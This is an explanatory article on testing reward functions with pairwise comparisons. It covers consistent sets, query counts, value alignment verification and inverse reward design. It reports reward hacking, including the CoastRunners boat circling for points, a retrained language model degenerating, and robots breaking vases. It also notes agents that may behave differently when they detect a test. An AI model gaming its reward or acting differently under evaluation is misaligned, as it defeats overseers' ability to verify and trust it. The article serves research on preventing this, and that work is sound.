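# Specifying reward functions with pairwise test cases, and how they fail to generalize

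## What a pairwise check tells you about a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each step of the software's behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the software to make the total as large as possible. If unintended behaviour gets the highest total, training will tend to produce it.

Designers therefore need a way to test a reward function. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) describe a common method, which is to train a system on the function and watch what it does. They point out that this takes a lot of computation, and that the designer may end up with a function that suits only one learning algorithm or one environment. A pairwise check takes less computation because it involves no training. The designer picks two outcomes, decides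 which is better, and checks whether the function gives that one the higher score. A short list of these checks works roughly like a set of unit tests for a program.

If one reward function passes a list of pairwise checks, many others would too. When the reward is a weighted sum, as it often is, you can use simple geometry to find exactly which others pass.

### A delivery robot and its score

Suppose a designer is writing a reward function for a robot that carries parcels around an office building. One complete run is called a trajectory. The designer cares about three features of a trajectory that a computer can count: parcels delivered, minutes taken and vases broken. Each feature has a weight, which is the number of points that one unit adds to or subtracts from the score. The designer chooses weights of 20 for a parcel, −1 for a minute and −11 for a vase.

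The robot loses a point every minute and gains 20 at each handover. The sum of these rewards over the whole trajectory is its return. (Many systems also discount, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. The robot example doesn't use discounting.) A policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each situation, such as whether it squeezes past the vase stand or takes the other corridor. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest average return.

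The true reward is what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the function the designer writes. Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score under the proxy reward while doing worse under the true reward.

φ(A) is the list of feature totals for trajectory A. A run that delivers one parcel in ten minutes and breaks nothing has φ(A) = (1, 10, 0). With weights w = (20, −1, −11), its return w·φ(A) is the sum of each weight times its feature total, or 20 − 10 − 0 = 10.

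### One check keeps half of the possible weights

For a score of this kind, "A above B" means that w·φ(A) is greater than w·φ(B), which is the same as

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0.

The check has no other content. Only the difference between the two outcomes enters it, and only the sign of the result matters.

Each possible choice of weights is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The difference φ(A) − φ(B) defines a flat surface through the origin. Weights on one side pass the check and weights on the other side fail, so each check keeps one half of the space, as *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also explains. Several checks keep only the region where all their halves overlap. That region is a cone with its tip at the origin, because multiplying passing weights by any positive number gives weights that also pass. The region is the consistent set, which contains all the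 reward functions that agree with every check so far. It is called the "version space" in learning theory and the "feasible set" in some work on robots.

Suppose the designer of the delivery robot writes three checks. The weights are p for a parcel, t for a minute and v for a vase, and we assume that a robot that never moves scores zero on all three features.

| Check | φ(A) − φ(B) | Condition on the weights | Margin with (20, −1, −11) | Margin with (20, −1, −200) |
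|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parcel in 10 minutes beats not moving | (1, 10, 0) | p + 10t > 0 | 10 | 10 |
| One parcel in 10 minutes beats one in 20 | (0, −10, 0) | t < 0 | 10 | 10 |
| One parcel in 20 minutes, no vase broken, beats one in 10 with a vase broken | (0, 10, −1) | v < 10t | 1 | 190 |

Both sets of weights pass every check. If each minute subtracts one point, the three conditions require only that a parcel add more than 10 points and a vase subtract more than 10, with no upper limit on either.

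Then the robot meets a case that was not on the list. It has delivered one parcel in ten minutes and could deliver a second in five more, but only by a route that knocks over a vase. Stopping gives a return of 10 under either function. With the vase at −11, continuing gives 40 − 15 − 11 = 14, so the robot breaks the vase. With the vase at −200, continuing gives −175, so the robot stops. If the designer wrote −11 but meant −200, the robot is reward hacking even though its reward function passed every test.

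More checks help only if they rule out functions that the existing checks allow. A natural fourth check would be that delivering one parcel in ten minutes without breaking a vase beats the same run with a vase broken. This requires v < 0, which already follows from the second and third checks, so it removes nothing. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives a procedure that tests a proposed pair by computing the smallest and largest score difference that any function in the consistent set can give. If both have the same sign, every remaining function orders the pair the same way and the answer adds no information, even if the difference could be anything from 1 to 10,000. The second parcel and the vase are the pair to ask about, because their score difference ranges from far below zero to far above it.

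The size of the consistent set is a less reliable guide. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) measures it as the share of a disk of possible weights that meets every constraint, and finds that some layouts of an environment narrow the reward to a thin wedge while others leave a much larger region. By a similar measure, the three checks on the delivery robot leave just under half a per cent of the directions in which the weights could point. But if the designer counts time in hours instead of minutes, the same checks leave about 10 per cent, even though the robot's decisions haven't changed. The half per cent also still contains both of the functions that treat the vase differently.

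If we add a fourth feature, litres of water spilled, its weight can take any value without affecting the checks. No water was spilled in any of the outcomes that the designer compared, so the fourth entry of every difference is zero and the fourth weight drops out of every condition. The weights (20, −1, −11, −50) pass, and so do (20, −1, −11, 1000), under which the best plan is to look for a bucket of water and tip it over. The same would happen if a litre were spilled in both outcomes of every check, because the difference would still be zero.

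### What no comparison from a shared start can detect

Some of the remaining freedom in a reward function is harmless. Multiplying all the weights by ten, to (200, −10, −110), multiplies every return by ten but changes no comparison. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats a linear score as a direction rather than a point, so with n features there are only n − 1 numbers to find. For the robot, these are how many minutes a parcel is worth and how many minutes a vase is worth. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies either, so a designer loses nothing by being unable to detect it.

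If a check requires only that A score at least as high as B, a reward function that is zero everywhere passes every such check. Requiring A to score strictly higher than B rules that function out. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem in the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the all-zero function, and a system that optimises it may do anything.

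The other harmless change is potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 and which designers use to speed up learning. Suppose the robot gains 5 points whenever it enters the kitchen and loses 5 whenever it leaves. A run that starts and ends outside the kitchen has the same return as before. In general, the designer chooses a function Φ that gives a number to each state, meaning each situation the robot can be in, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. With γ = 1 the additions along a trajectory are

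(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … ,

and everything cancels except the last potential minus the first. The definition sets Φ to zero at states where a run ends, so the trajectory as a whole loses Φ(s₀) and nothing else. Discounting does not disturb the cancellation. Two trajectories that begin in the same state lose the same amount and keep their order.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for tasks with no fixed end, shaping preserves all orderings if and only if the things compared have the same distribution of starting states. Suppose the kitchen has potential 5 and the hall 0, and a run worth 10 starts in the kitchen while a run worth 8 starts in the hall. Shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state, so the runs are then worth 5 and 8, and their order reverses. A designer who compares runs from different starting points can therefore reject a good reward function. Comparisons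 for language models are similar because they usually involve two answers to the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that adding any term that depends only on the prompt changes no preference.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked what remains undetermined even after infinitely many comparisons. They add a third item to rescaling and shaping, namely the reward for any step that the system cannot reach from its starting states. If the robot cannot get onto the roof, no run includes the roof, and the function may assign any reward there. This is harmless only while the robot stays in the same building. They point out that the old data guarantee nothing about a new environment whose reachable states are very different.

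They also show that a plain ordering of sure outcomes may leave more open than these three items, because it ranks outcomes without showing how much better one is than another. A designer can estimate this difference by comparing gambles, such as a small chance of a crash against a slow but certain trip.

### How many comparisons it takes

The number of checks needed to determine the weights, up to scale, depends on how the pairs arise. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, studied how to learn a hidden weight vector in d dimensions from examples labeled by which side they fall on of the flat surface it defines through the origin. A pairwise check has this form, with φ(A) − φ(B) as the example. They assumed that the labels are correct and that the examples are drawn from a log-concave distribution, a broad family that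 includes the bell curve and the uniform distribution over any convex shape. The aim is to label all but a fraction ε of new examples correctly.

With d features and a target error of ε, a learner needs on the order of d/ε comparisons if they are drawn at random, and no method using random comparisons can do better by more than a constant factor. If the learner can choose each comparison based on earlier answers, it needs on the order of d·log(1/ε), apart from some smaller terms, and Balcan and Long prove a lower bound of the same order. Ignoring the constants, which the theorems do not settle, ten features and an error of 1% require 1,000 random comparisons or about 66 chosen ones. An error of 0.1% requires 10,000 random comparisons or about 100 chosen ones.

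A well-chosen question cuts the set of reward functions consistent with the answers so far roughly in half, whatever the answer is, so each extra binary digit of precision takes about one question per feature. Random questions become less useful as the set shrinks, because the remaining functions all order most random pairs the same way. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, compare choosing questions well to an eye test, in which an optometrist finds one prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times.

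Their own result concerns a fixed list of n objects with known positions in d dimensions. Choosing comparisons adaptively recovers the full ranking after a number of comparisons proportional to d·log n on average, while choosing them at random requires comparing almost all the pairs. With 100 objects in three dimensions there are 4,950 pairs, and their formula implies that a random half of them has at most about a one in eight chance of determining the ranking.

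Predicting new answers is easier than finding the weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) confirms that, when pairs are random and answers are correct, on the order of d/ε comparisons are enough to predict further answers drawn from the same source. The weights may still never be identified. In the paper's counterexample, more of every feature is better, and one option in every pair is ahead on all features. Every set of weights that favors more of each feature then gives the same answers, so even a million such pairs would not narrow down the weights.

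This is uncomfortably close to how people write checks by hand. Comparisons have obvious answers when A is at least as good as B on every count, such as ten minutes against twenty with everything else equal. These comparisons establish the sign of a weight but not its size. Of the three checks on the robot, the third provides most of the information about vases because it weighs one loss against another.

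Ge and colleagues show that a learner that can construct its own pairs can recover the weights themselves to within ε using on the order of d·log(√d/ε) questions. Their method runs a binary search along each axis of the weight space in turn, constructing each question so that its surface passes near the middle of the remaining interval. This requires outcomes with whatever combination of features the search uses, and some of those outcomes may be strange to show a person.

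Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare hypothetical overall results of a heart-transplant allocation policy, and their algorithm needed roughly 40 questions per participant. They also show that without the weighted sum, assuming only that more of each good thing is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of features.

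### When the answers are noisy

People do not answer every comparison the same way twice, least of all when the options are close. The standard way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A depends on how far apart the two returns are:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B))),

where G is the return. Equal returns give one half, and a large gap gives near certainty. Take the third check on the robot, with the vase at −11. The careful run returns 20 − 20 = 0 and the careless one 20 − 10 − 11 = −1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a designer with these weights prefers the careful run 73 per cent of the time and the careless one 27 per cent. A single answer is then weak evidence. Ge and colleagues deal with this by asking the same question repeatedly and going with the majority, and if the answers are independent, five repetitions bring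 the chance of a wrong verdict down to about one in eight.

A learner can infer more from answers with this kind of noise than from perfect answers. A noiseless check gives the same result for vase weights of −11 and −200. With noise, a hundred answers that split 73 to 27 suggest a gap of about 1 and, if each minute subtracts one point, a vase weight near −11. At −200 the gap would be 190, and the designer would never choose the careless run. If the amount of noise is known, the learner can also infer the scale of the weights, because multiplying them by ten would raise 73 per cent to 99.995. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result, but note that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

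Real answers need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting the model anyway yields the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the true pattern of preferences. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the answers followed the model and 6.6 when they did not. More data will not remove the part of the error that comes from the wrong model. Noise does not help with the spilled water either. For weighted sums, the paper's bound on the error grows as the compared pairs vary less in their direction of least variation, and the bound becomes infinite if a feature never varies.

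### How a function that passes can still be wrong

Pairwise checks can leave a weight too loosely constrained, as with the vase at −11. Adding the check that one parcel in ten minutes with no vase broken beats two parcels in fifteen minutes with one broken rules out −11 but still allows −16. At −16, the robot will break a vase for two extra parcels at five minutes each, since 40 − 10 − 16 is above zero. Even at −200, it will do so for fourteen. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain can outweigh any penalty, so the checks have to cover the largest trade the robot will ever meet. No finite weight can express the view that no number of parcels justifies a broken vase.

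A feature can be on the list but never vary, like the water. One check in which it differs would at least fix the sign of its weight, but somebody has to think of that check. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, attribute this difficulty to limited working memory. In their example, a person teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen is careful around the hot stove but doesn't consistently keep the knife away from people. Limited attention also affects comparisons. In their model, an answer carries no information if the two trajectories agree on every feature the person attends to, however much they differ in other features.

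A feature can also be missing from the list, and then no choice of weights can make up for it. For example, the people in the office may mind noise when the function has no term for it. If a quiet run and a loud one each have one parcel in ten minutes and no broken vase, their difference in features is (0, 0, 0). Every set of weights scores them equally, so none satisfies a test that prefers the quiet run, and the consistent set is empty. That is a useful warning, but a designer who thought to compare a quiet run with a loud one would probably have listed noise already.

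Perhaps more often, the missing feature is correlated with a listed one. If fast runs are loud and the designer judges a slow, quiet run better, the check requires t > 0. This contradicts the earlier check that ten minutes beats twenty, so the designer will notice the problem. Without that earlier check, the designer gets no warning, and the robot earns points for every extra minute it takes. Even the proof by Brown and colleagues that a small set of questions can certify a robot's reward function assumes that the human and the robot use the same features.

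## A driver's test: when a few checks are enough

Under the right assumptions, two pairwise checks can prove that a robot will behave well everywhere in its environment. Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum show this in *Value Alignment Verification*, where they try to design a kind of driver's test for robots with as few questions as possible. For each question, an examiner presents two trajectories, the robot reports which has the higher return under its own reward function, and the examiner compares the answer with the human's preference.

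Brown and colleagues count a robot as aligned if every policy that is best under the robot's reward function is also best under the human's. The two functions can assign quite different numbers. If two routes tie for best under the human's function, the robot is still aligned if its own function ranks the left one higher. It is not aligned if its function ranks a bad route as highly as the best one, because it may then take the bad route. A looser version of the definition allows the robot's behaviour to fall short of the best possible return by a small amount ε.

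The guarantee holds only if the robot is rational, meaning it always follows a policy that is best under its own reward function, and if the robot's and the human's reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. The examiner must also either know the human's weights or have asked the human enough beforehand to choose good questions.

### Two questions on an island

In one of the paper's examples, a robot crosses an island laid out as a grid. The human's reward is +50 for the goal, −1 for each land cell and −50 for each water cell. The resulting test has two comparisons, which check that the robot prefers reaching the goal to walking over more land, and prefers crossing land to crossing water.

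An island of six cells is small enough to show by hand where such a pair comes from.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A (land) | water | goal |
| B (land) | C (land) | D (land) |

The robot moves one cell up, down, left or right and collects the reward of each cell it enters. The run ends at the goal, and there is no discounting. From A, the human's best route goes down and along the bottom row, for a return of 50 − 3 = 47. Cutting across the water gives 50 − 50 = 0.

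The examiner starts by listing what the human's plan requires. For each cell, the examiner compares the best move with each worse move, assuming that the robot returns to the best plan right after the worse move, and subtracts one set of feature totals from the other. Each difference cuts the space of weights in half, as any pairwise check does. By the policy improvement theorem, if no single departure from a plan raises the return, whichever cell it starts from, then no combination of departures does either, so the examiner only has to consider single wrong moves.

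This island allows seven wrong moves. Together, these moves produce three different conditions on L, the robot's weight for a land cell, and W, its weight for a water cell.

| Robot is at | Best route | Route with one wrong move | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Up to the goal | Left to C, back to D, then the goal | L < 0 |
| C | Right to D, then the goal | Up through the water, then the goal | W < L |
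| A | Three land cells, then the goal | Right through the water, then the goal | W < 3L |

The other four wrong moves only add land cells to the route, so they repeat the first condition.

Next the examiner removes the conditions that follow from others, using linear programming, a fast method for finding the smallest value a weighted sum can take under a set of constraints. For W < L, the examiner checks whether the sum L − W can drop below zero while the other conditions hold. It can't, because L − W equals (3L − W) + 2(−L), and the other two conditions make both parts positive. The examiner therefore drops W < L and keeps the other two conditions, since neither follows from the other.

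That leaves two questions for the robot. Is it better to enter the goal now or after two more land cells? Is it better to reach the goal over three land cells or through one water cell? A robot with weights of 10 for the goal, −2 for land and −100 for water answers both correctly, and it will walk around the water from every land cell, as the human wants. A robot with weights of 50, −1 and −2 gets the second question wrong, and from A it would go through the water, because that route scores 48 and the land route scores 47.

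On an island like this, two conditions are enough, no matter how many cells there are. Every route in the comparisons ends at the goal, so the goal's weight cancels and only L and W matter. The conditions therefore define a wedge in a plane, and a wedge has at most two edges. With more features, the region can have many more sides, and the test may need a question for each one.

Any robot that passes the test is aligned, but an aligned robot can sometimes fail. If two moves in some cell tie for best by the human's standards, the test requires the robot to rank both above every worse move. A robot that ranks one of them first and the other below a bad move will fail, even though it behaves perfectly.

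### Why watching the robot is not enough

An examiner might prefer to put the robot on the island and see where it goes. If it walks down from A, going down must be at least as good as wading under its reward function. But the two could be tied, as they are under the all-zero function, and then the robot may wade the next day. Observed moves can't rule out such ties, so no number of them can verify exact alignment, which concerns every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function. When the examiner can see only actions, Brown and colleagues have to rely on heuristic tests.

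These heuristics can still work well in practice. In *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) rebuilt the method from scratch for grid worlds. They also tested it with a larger set of moves and with rewards that were not weighted sums of the features. They report that both the exact algorithms and the heuristics were highly accurate, failing few good robots and passing few bad ones.

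Observed behaviour can also be more informative than a single comparison when the roles are reversed and a human is teaching a robot. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares demonstrations with pairwise comparisons, using five queries of each. Demonstrations narrow down the possible rewards more, because one demonstration implies that the chosen route is better than all its alternatives. With unlimited queries, comparisons do better because they can rank two poor trajectories against each other, which a demonstration of the best route never does.

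### When the examiner has to ask the human first

People can't usually write down their weights, so Brown and colleagues also used a driving simulator to build tests from a person's answers to comparisons. They first used a simulated human so they could tell which robots were really aligned. They obtained a six-question test from 100 elicited preferences, and it classified robots with 100 per cent accuracy. Going beyond 50 preferences improved the tests only slightly.

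Each robot has to answer only the six questions, but the human has to answer 100 to produce them. Testing a single robot this way saves no effort, but the method is useful when the examiner can reuse the test on many robots or on each new version of one.

A pilot with labels from real people reached 72 per cent, far below the 100 per cent reached in simulation. The simulated result is probably a poor guide to how the test would do outside the simulator. A simulated human is built with weights, but a real driver's answers are noisy and may depend on features that the simulator leaves out.

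Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, encountered the problem of too few answers with language models. They trained models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from pairs of texts, one by the trained model and one by the original. Like Brown and colleagues, they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features, which here were numbers the language model computes from the text. They kept a range of possible weights and narrowed it over five rounds of pairs. As a check, they retrained the original model using a reward with the average of the weights that remained plausible.

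After the first round, this retraining led to reward hacking. The model's text drifted off topic, repeated itself and ended abruptly, which kept toxic words out but made it useless. From the second round on, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the classifier itself. Stopping after one round would have left the examiner with a reward function that fitted the pairs seen so far but was unsafe to optimise.

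The method was less accurate for helpfulness. The recovered reward scored the preferred answer higher in about 73 per cent of pairs, and increasing the model's size from one billion to eight billion parameters barely changed this. A weighted sum of these features may not be able to express what makes an answer helpful.

### Two queries for every environment

Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can verify a rational robot across infinitely many environments, as long as the environments have the same states and human reward. They may differ in which moves are possible and where those moves lead.

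These queries are far larger than the comparisons on the island, because the examiner can design any environment from the given states and each query reveals what the robot would do in every state of it. Lotteries show why two such queries can be enough. The human's reward can be scaled so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the first environment, a robot in a state that scores 0.6 can either stay there forever or enter a lottery that sends it to the best state forever with probability 0.59 and to the worst state otherwise. An aligned robot stays. In the second environment, the probability is 0.61, so an aligned robot enters the lottery.

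The two choices together show that the robot's reward for this state lies between 0.59 and 0.61 on the same scale. Each state has its own lottery, so two queries on a grid of 36 cells yield 72 choices. If every reward is within 0.01 of the human's, the robot's best policy in a task with no fixed end loses at most 2 per cent of the gap between the best and worst conceivable returns.

For a physical robot, the examiner would need a building whose corridors lead at random to the best or the worst room. This is easy to set up in simulation, but the test works only if the robot behaves there as it would in the real building. So the theorem shows that the number of queries need not grow with the number of environments, but it assumes that the examiner has complete control over the environment and can see the robot's whole policy.

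### Where the guarantee stops

Suppose the robot with weights of 50, −1 and −50 passes the test on the six-cell island, then moves to a second island where cell C is marsh. The human's weight for marsh is −100 and the robot's is 0. From A, the human would rather wade, for a return of 0. The robot takes the bottom row, which returns 50 − 2 = 48 under its own weights but 50 − 2 − 100 = −52 under the human's. The test on the first island didn't include marsh, just as the delivery robot's checks didn't include spilled water.

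*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves the general version. If trajectories in a second environment can differ in a way that trajectories in the first never do, then even unlimited feedback in the first can't rule out some wrong reward functions that feedback in the second would. The two-query theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only environments made of states the examiner has already listed.

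The remedy is to ask questions in several environments. Brown (2025), in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, names unit tests for reward functions and policies as a research goal. The 2026 paper on machine teaching, from the same laboratory, presents a method that first picks environments that add new conditions on the weights and then picks questions within them. It was tested on 50 layouts of a grid world with lava, ten of them held out from teaching. When the questions were comparisons, the method used between seven and eight layouts on average, and the learned reward led to almost no loss on the held-out ten. Spreading the same number of questions evenly over the layouts left a clear loss, in part because two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava. But the teacher in these experiments knows the true weights,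 the held-out layouts contain no new features, and the method doesn't yet handle noisy human answers.

Features that always occur together cause similar trouble. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2024), in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, give the example of a self-driving car trained on trajectories in which every dog is with a person. A reward for stopping for pedestrians with dogs fits these data as well as a reward for stopping for pedestrians or dogs, and the two differ only when a dog is alone. They propose having the car report how much each feature contributes to its reward, so that a critic who sees a low figure for dogs can object before the car encounters a dog alone.

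For a weighted sum, they show that one correct explanation from the critic is enough to determine the reward, but the explanation is then the list of weights, which designers find hard to write. A more realistic critic can only say which of two explanations looks better. By their formula, seven such answers on randomly generated pairs remove 99 per cent of the ambiguity.

The assumption that the robot is rational can fail simply because the robot has learned a poor policy for the right reward function. It will then answer every comparison correctly and still walk into the water. A robot might also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for this by letting an agent's policy depend on any extra information it has when it acts. If that information reveals the test, two agents with different objectives can give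 identical answers throughout, and adding questions of the same sort won't distinguish them.

Without assumptions like these, a short test is unlikely to be enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that finitely many observations cannot in general establish that a property holds for an open-ended range of inputs. This problem doesn't arise on the island because it has only six cells and three weights.

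An examiner can settle for a statistical guarantee instead. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) replace the single reward function with a large population of specific requirements, such as keeping collisions below some rate in hazardous situations. The examiner draws requirements at random and tests whether the system meets them, without assuming anything about features or rationality. The examiner scores each violation as the square of its size, which ranges from 0 to 1. Their simplest method needs 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 test cases to estimate, within 0.1 and with 95 per cent confidence, how much worse the system does on the population than on the requirements used in training. The result is an average, so the system can completely violate a requirement that makes up one ten-thousandth of the population and add no more than 0.0001 to the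 score.

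## Inverse reward design: reading a reward in light of what was tested

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats and earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for making progress around it. OpenAI trained a system on this score, assuming that a boat with a high score would also finish the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the system instead learned to steer the boat in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, it scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

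A few pairwise checks would probably not have caught this. Someone comparing a fast, clean race with a slow one would likely have seen the score rank them correctly. To catch the problem, they would have had to compare a finished race with endless circling, which they would first have had to imagine. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. Potential-based shaping can't change the best policy, because the rewards it adds cancel out over a full lap. In the lagoon, the boat gained points on every lap without losing any.

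### Treating the written reward as evidence

In the races the designers had in mind, scoring points and winning coincided, so their choice of score was equally good evidence of wanting points and of wanting wins. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this kind of ambiguity. It treats a written reward function as evidence about the true one, but informative only about the environments its designer was considering.

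"Inverse Reward Design" uses a running example in which an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that crosses lawns and dirt paths. The robot should reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. The robot later encounters lava, which the engineer never considered.

The method needs a model of how designers choose reward functions. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights that the designer writes down, and M the training environment, meaning the one the designer has in mind. A robot that optimises w̃ in M behaves in a certain way, and φ̃ stands for the average feature totals of that behaviour. The designer model is

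P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The product w*·φ̃ is the expected true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces. Designers are therefore likely to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. The number β is how reliable they are. At β = 0 they pick a proxy at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick one that produces the best behaviour available.

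The robot knows w̃ and has to infer w*, which it can do with Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, P(w), the probability of each set of weights before anyone wrote a reward function. It ends with a posterior, the probability of each set given what the designer wrote:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

The normalizing constant Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ is the feature totals that each proxy leads to in M. Without it, the robot would favour weights that give a high return whichever proxy the designer wrote. If some candidate w gives 1,000 points for reaching the target, every route to the target has a high return, but this doesn't explain why the designer chose one proxy over another. Dividing by Z(w) cancels the 1,000 points.

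Computing Z(w) is hard because there may be infinitely many proxies, and finding φ for each requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first, Sample-Z, draws a limited number of proxies, plans with each and adds up the results.

The second, MaxEnt-Z, replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all trajectories in the training environment, raised to the power β, which is higher for a more skilled designer. The calculation is then the same as in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave under the proxy in the training environment and treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

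### A training map without lava

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and one over two cells of grass. Each dirt cell subtracts one point. The designer gives grass a weight of −4, so the dirt route scores −6, the grass route scores −8, and the robot takes the dirt route. For simplicity, assume the designer could have written only one other proxy, with grass at −1, which would have made the robot take the grass route.

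Under the robot's prior, the true grass weight is equally likely to be −4 or −1, and the true lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The prior treats the two weights as independent. Let β be 1.

If the true grass weight is −4, the dirt route is better by 2 points, and the designer writes the −4 proxy with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 88 per cent. If the true weight is −1, the dirt route is worse by 4 points, and that probability is under 2 per cent. The designer did write −4, so the posterior probability that the true weight is −4 is 98 per cent. With a less reliable designer, at β = 0.1, it would be 58 per cent.

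This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to the behaviour each proxy produces. Writing a reward function here has the same effect as answering one noisy pairwise check about two routes in the training environment. With more proxies, the designer picks one behaviour out of many, but the evidence still comes only from how those behaviours differ in the training environment.

Neither route contains lava, so the lava weight has no effect on the comparison, just as the spilled water had none for the delivery robot. The designer is equally likely to write this proxy whether lava is worth −10, 0 or 10, so the posterior on lava is the same as the prior, one third for each value. Even if the designer had entered a number for lava, the robot would learn nothing from it. The robot would learn about lava only if the prior linked the lava and grass weights, for example because people who mind grass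 usually mind lava more.

### Planning for the worst case

Suppose the robot then reaches a new map with a short route over two dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour over six dirt cells.

| True lava weight | Return across the lava | Return by the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| 10 | 8 | −6 |
| Average | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | −12 | −6 |

A robot that follows the written reward literally drives across the lava, because that reward assigns lava no points. So does a robot that maximises the average return over the posterior, because averaging over many sets of weights gives the same plan as using their average. Hadfield-Menell made this point in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). From what this robot can infer, lava might even help it reach the gold.

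The robot in the 2017 paper therefore plans for the worst case. It samples weight vectors from the posterior and looks for the trajectory whose lowest return across those samples is highest. In the table, the worst case is −12 for crossing the lava and −6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

The inference establishes only that the lava weight is unknown. The robot's caution comes from its planner and needs a separate justification. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why the robot shouldn't just maximise expected return, Hadfield-Menell answered that worst-case planning stands in for background knowledge that some surprises are catastrophic. A designer could put that knowledge into the prior instead. If the possible lava weights were −100, 0 and 10, their average would be −30, and a robot maximising expected return would avoid the lava too. But the designer would then have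 to choose the −100, and worst-case planning lets them be less specific.

Worst-case planning also depends on the baseline against which the robot measures returns. Suppose it scores each route relative to the lava route. The lava route then scores 0 under every lava weight, and the detour scores 6, −4 or −14. The detour's worst case is −14, so the robot drives across the lava. If it scores both routes relative to the detour, the detour scores 0 and the lava route scores −6, 4 or 14. The lava route's worst case is now −6, so the robot takes the detour. Its choice changes even though the ranking of the two routes under each lava weight stays the same.

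Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that the first attempt at worst-case planning "totally failed", and that it took a long time to find out why. Adding a constant to all returns doesn't change the designer model's probabilities, so the inference left these constants at arbitrary values. The constants then affected which sampled weights counted as the worst more than the rewards themselves did.

The solution is to choose a point on which all the sampled reward functions must agree, and this choice determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain. If every function assigns zero to the starting state, the robot tends to stay where it is. If they instead assign zero to the average features from the training environment, the robot tries to match what it would have done there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried comparing each trajectory with all the others available, but the training average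 worked best in a pilot comparison. They think this is because the test maps usually still allowed a route like those in training, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

The pilot also compared two ways of taking the minimum. A robot can find the worst set of weights for the whole trajectory or for each step separately. The step-by-step method was much more robust. A likely reason is that the robot has only a limited sample of weights. If two kinds of terrain are unfamiliar and a third of the samples penalise each one, only about one sample in nine penalises both. The step-by-step method doesn't need a sample that penalises both, because it can use one set of weights for the first terrain and another for the second.

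### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where the robot moves one cell at a time. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared it with the share for a robot that maximized the proxy reward as written.

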